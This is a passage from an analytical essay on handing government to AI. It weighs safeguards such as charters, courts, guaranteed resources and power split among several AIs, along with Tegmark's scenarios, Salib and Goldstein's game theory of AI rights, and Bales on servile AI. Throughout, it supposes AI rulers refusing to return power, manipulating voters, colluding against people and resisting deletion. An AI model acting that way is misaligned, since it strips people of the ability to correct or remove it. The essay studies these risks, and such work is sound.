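People could also reserve some matters for themselves, such as going to war, amending the charter and bringing up children. This answers Kant's complaint about rulers who decide how their subjects ought to be happy. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a similar limit, under which AI systems must not infringe on people's "autonomous sphere". The rights that protect citizens from the state would also protect them from AI. The paper predicts that even authoritarian governments would agree, since none of them wants dangerous AI violating rights on its own initiative. But these governments might be less willing to forbid violations that they had ordered themselves.

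A list of matters reserved for humans also needs somebody to interpret it. Suppose the charter leaves schools to parents and public health to the AI, and the AI closes the schools during an epidemic. If the AI decides whether the closure is a school matter or a health matter, it can make the list as short as it likes.

An independent court could settle such disputes, and an elected assembly could hear complaints and overturn decisions. Both would meet Pettit's demand that people be able to contest the power over them. They would also help a well-meaning AI, which might not otherwise find out why pensioners cared so much about a library. But Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78 that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and rely on the executive to carry out their rulings, so an AI executive would have to enforce rulings against itself.

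A guaranteed share of resources would protect people from losing the means to live once nobody needed their work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Alaskans responded in 2018 by electing a governor who had promised larger dividends, but people under an AI would have no such election. They might be safer owning land and power stations than depending on a payment, provided nobody could talk them into selling.

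People who voted against the handover could have a right to live outside the system, in districts that governed themselves. This would partly answer the objection that a majority cannot sign away everyone's control, but the dissenters would still live beside an extremely powerful AI. In 1868, the United States promised the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills. An army expedition found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back. An AI might likewise respect the districts until it needed something in them, or until it suspected them of building a rival.

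The last promise is to divide power among several AIs, so that if one went wrong the others could stop it. It is the only one of the six that doesn't rely on people to enforce it. However, the AIs might keep the peace with one another at people's expense. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried that the others would grow too strong. To keep the balance, they had divided all of Poland among themselves by 1795.

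### Central banks, courts, trustees and regents

People have often given power away within limits, and some of these arrangements have worked well for centuries. Independent central banks have no soldiers, so the usual danger is that politicians will interfere with them too much. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. If an AI were stronger than the legislature, the danger would be that nobody could dismiss it.

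A constitutional court is closer to a handover, because it has the final say over what the constitution means and elected politicians often cannot overrule it. But it depends on other people to carry out its rulings. After the US Supreme Court decided in favour of two missionaries in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Georgia kept them in prison for another ten months. That was an injustice, but people's ability to ignore a court also protects them if it issues monstrous orders. They would lose that protection under an AI with its own police robots, because it could enforce its orders without their help.

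A governing AI would be roughly like a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit, and one rule of English trust law would suit a handover. Since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property in a trust have been able to end it and take the property without proving that the trustee did anything wrong. A trustee who refused would lose in court, but the beneficiaries could not enforce the judgment if the trustee controlled the bailiffs.

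The closest precedent for such a handover is a regent, who rules for a monarch who is too young, because regents have commanded armies. Philippe of Orléans governed France for the young Louis XV and gave up the regency in 1723, when the king came of age at thirteen. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector for his twelve-year-old nephew Edward V in 1483 and made himself king within three months. He still needed nobles to fight for him, and two years later he lost his crown and his life in a battle where some of them changed sides.

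All these people and institutions were weaker than everyone around them combined. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, wants to preserve this check in an age of automated soldiers and officials by setting power against power, as the American founders tried to do. He also wants AI actions that seriously affect bystanders' safety or property to be traceable to a responsible human or an organisation that humans control. A complete handover would break that rule, because no human would be responsible for the AI's decisions.

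People might keep some leverage under a partial handover. They could let the AI make the decisions but insist that humans carry them out, as police officers, soldiers and power-station engineers. If the AI broke the charter, they could refuse to work. The country would lose much of the speed and low cost that made AI rule attractive, and a persuasive AI might convince the engineers to keep working. But this arrangement would at least give people leverage, which none of the six promises does by itself.

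### Whether its own values could hold it

Orléans gave up his regency, and a defender of handover could say that a trustworthy AI would also give power back without being forced, just as a decent person repays a loan that the lender has forgotten. The AI might even be steadier than a human ruler, who may come to enjoy being in charge. Bostrom argued in his paper on the orthogonality thesis that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, because its future self will pursue them only if it still has them. An AI that valued keeping its word would therefore try to preserve that value.

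People can rely on a right to take control back only if the AI has certain values, and concern for their welfare isn't enough. Suppose an AI has run hospitals for thirty years when voters ask for them back, and it correctly predicts that 10,000 more patients will die if humans run them. An AI that cared only about people's welfare would have a strong reason to refuse, while one that valued their right to decide would warn them and then return the hospitals. The AI would have to respect people's decisions even when it knew they were making a mistake. It would also have to be unwilling to manipulate them, because otherwise it could hold the promised votes but influence voters so that it always won.

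Small risks would also add up, as they do when models build their successors. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing the right values becomes about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Human governments go bad far more often than that, but people have usually managed to replace them eventually.

A charter would be useful even for an AI with good values, because the AI could still misunderstand what people want, and a court or assembly could correct it. An AI with the wrong values might ignore the charter, but the charter would still help while control was passing to the AI. If the AI missed a fixed date for returning control of the ports, everyone would notice, and people who still ran the power stations could respond. Once the handover was complete, people would be relying on the AI's values.

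### Three of Tegmark's futures

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve ways life with advanced AI might turn out. In three of them, a superintelligence has power over humanity and keeps at least some people alive.

Max Tegmark's benevolent dictator is an AI that has ended disease and poverty. It works out what makes people flourish and divides the Earth into sectors. People might live by strict religious rules in one sector and pursue pleasure in another, and they can travel between them. Everywhere, the AI forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade its surveillance or build another superintelligence. His protector god intervenes only to prevent disasters and hides so well that people feel in control. His zookeeper keeps a few humans much as people keep rare animals.

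| Safeguard | Benevolent dictator | Protector god | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control back | No | No | No |
| Matters reserved to humans | Each sector's own laws | Almost everything, while the AI permits it | None |
| Courts or assemblies that can overrule the AI | No | No | No |
| Share of resources | Generous | Whatever people produce | Enough to keep them alive |
| Living outside the system | Only in another sector | No, though it may feel that way | No |
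| Several AIs | The AI forbids rivals | No | No |

The table gives the same answer for the dictator, the god and the zoo on every safeguard that would let people resist the AI, even though many people would happily live under the first two and nobody would choose the zoo. The dictator's subjects live better than the zookeeper's because their ruler has better values. If those values changed, they would have no more protection than the people in the zoo.

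The protector god leaves people the most to decide, yet it may be the hardest of the three to justify. People who don't know they have a ruler can't agree to it or complain about what it does. They could perhaps vote for such an AI and ask it to make them forget, but their children would have no choice. The dictator at least rules openly, so its subjects could ask it for a court or a vote. Tegmark expects many of them to be dissatisfied, because they have no say in humanity's future and some resent the surveillance or want more children than the AI allows.

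### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a reason to keep the peace even if they lack good values. They consider AIs that are misaligned, plan strategically and are roughly as capable as humans. The law treats such an AI as its developer's property, so the developer can delete it and replace it with a more obedient one. In their model, this gives the AI a reason to resist and people a reason to strike first.

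| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for the AI |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0 for people, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

As with the two firms that automated their management, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

A law against deleting AIs might not help much. An AI will obey only if obeying is worth more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people can provide this only out of their own gains. If people could gain 5,000 by exploiting an obedient AI, they could give up 1,500 and still do better than by leaving it alone. But if they could gain only 3,999, giving up 1,000 would leave them with 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then have a reason to attack. AIs would also expect people to repeal a law that took so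 much from them.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. An AI might then supply a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example, if each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could get by attacking. Courts can enforce each of these small contracts, although they could never enforce a promise not to go to war.

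The result depends on both sides expecting trade to last. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance after each exchange that trade would end for good, the exchanges would be worth only 3,000 on average, and a surprise attack would be worth more. Larger gains from trade would fix this. Attacking also remains the best response to an attack, so each side still needs some confidence that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think law can help provide this confidence by giving everyone the same expectations.

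They would not give AIs every right that people have. If an AI had a right to copy itself, its copies could soon outnumber humans. One with a right to improve itself could quickly become too strong, and one with a right to privacy could hide its abilities. They are undecided about whether AIs should vote, because foreign companies manage without a vote. Governments rarely tax such companies into ruin, since doing so would lose them the trade. After a handover, people would be in the companies' position, with property but no vote. They could expect similar restraint only while the AI gained something from them.

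An AI might keep gaining from trade with humans for longer than one would expect. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Even if it could repair its computers better than any human, it might pay humans to do it and save its scarce computing power for primes. But this trade works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it were short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it would have a reason to take all the power and let them starve. An AI strong enough to govern everyone might also force people to repair its computers instead of paying them. Salib and Goldstein's model excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, so their proposal is better at keeping the peace without a handover than at protecting people after one.

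*Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes a social contract for superintelligence. AIs would own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they need to exist, and nobody could take these away. The paper argues that AIs would want to keep the contract partly because it would protect them from one another. This is plausible if there are many AIs of similar strength, but they could agree to protect one another and leave people out.

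Rights of this kind could still make it easier for an AI to give up power. Rulers who expect prison or death when they step down have a strong reason to stay. People could remove an AI from government without deleting it, just as voters can dismiss a minister without taking away her house. But the former ruler might remain dangerous. Augusto Pinochet kept command of Chile's army for eight years after he left the presidency in 1990.

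If the dismissed AI did become dangerous, people would need to switch it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights need not prevent this, because courts routinely balance conflicting human rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that balancing rights in this way may suit advanced AI better than the rules for defective products, since an open legal process would decide which risks were unacceptable. An AI could do a lot of harm before a hearing, so people would have to be able to stop it first and hold the hearing afterwards, as police can arrest someone before a trial.

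### A ruler made to serve

Giving an AI values that would make it return power when asked may be unfair to it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers future AIs that matter morally for their own sake and are designed to want only to serve people. They are happy and could leave at any time, though they never will. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, their ability to govern themselves.

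Bales objects to AI servants for two main reasons. First, an AI servant wants to clean a room only because a person wants it clean, so none of its aims are really its own. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. The AI would be even more servile, since she has some wishes of her own. Second, its makers would have shaped its desires for their own benefit, which treats it as a tool. He thinks Labradors are different because they want many things besides fetching what people throw.

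One objection is that the AI loses nothing, because it enjoys its life and would not otherwise exist. Bales replies that a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly, even if the child's life is better than no life. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends designing robots that want to serve. Chomanski thinks that making AI servants may well be immoral, but that criminal law should not forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

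Bales thinks it would still be wrong to create an AI ruler that cared only about doing good, because beings should not be created as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". Designers could give the ruler other interests and let it reconsider its aims, but then it might reconsider its promise to return power. They could also try to build a ruler with no moral status, though Bales points out that nobody understands moral status well enough to be sure of succeeding.

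Bales claims only that there are strong reasons against making willing servants, so the safety of everyone on Earth might outweigh those reasons. Safety and avoiding servitude may also conflict less than they seem to. Bales objects to an AI whose every desire depends on someone else's, but an AI ruler that kept its promises could have many desires of its own. A judge who could never bring herself to take a bribe is not the servant of the people in her courtroom. Similarly, an AI might love mathematics, have friends and be unable to bring itself to stay in office after losing a vote.
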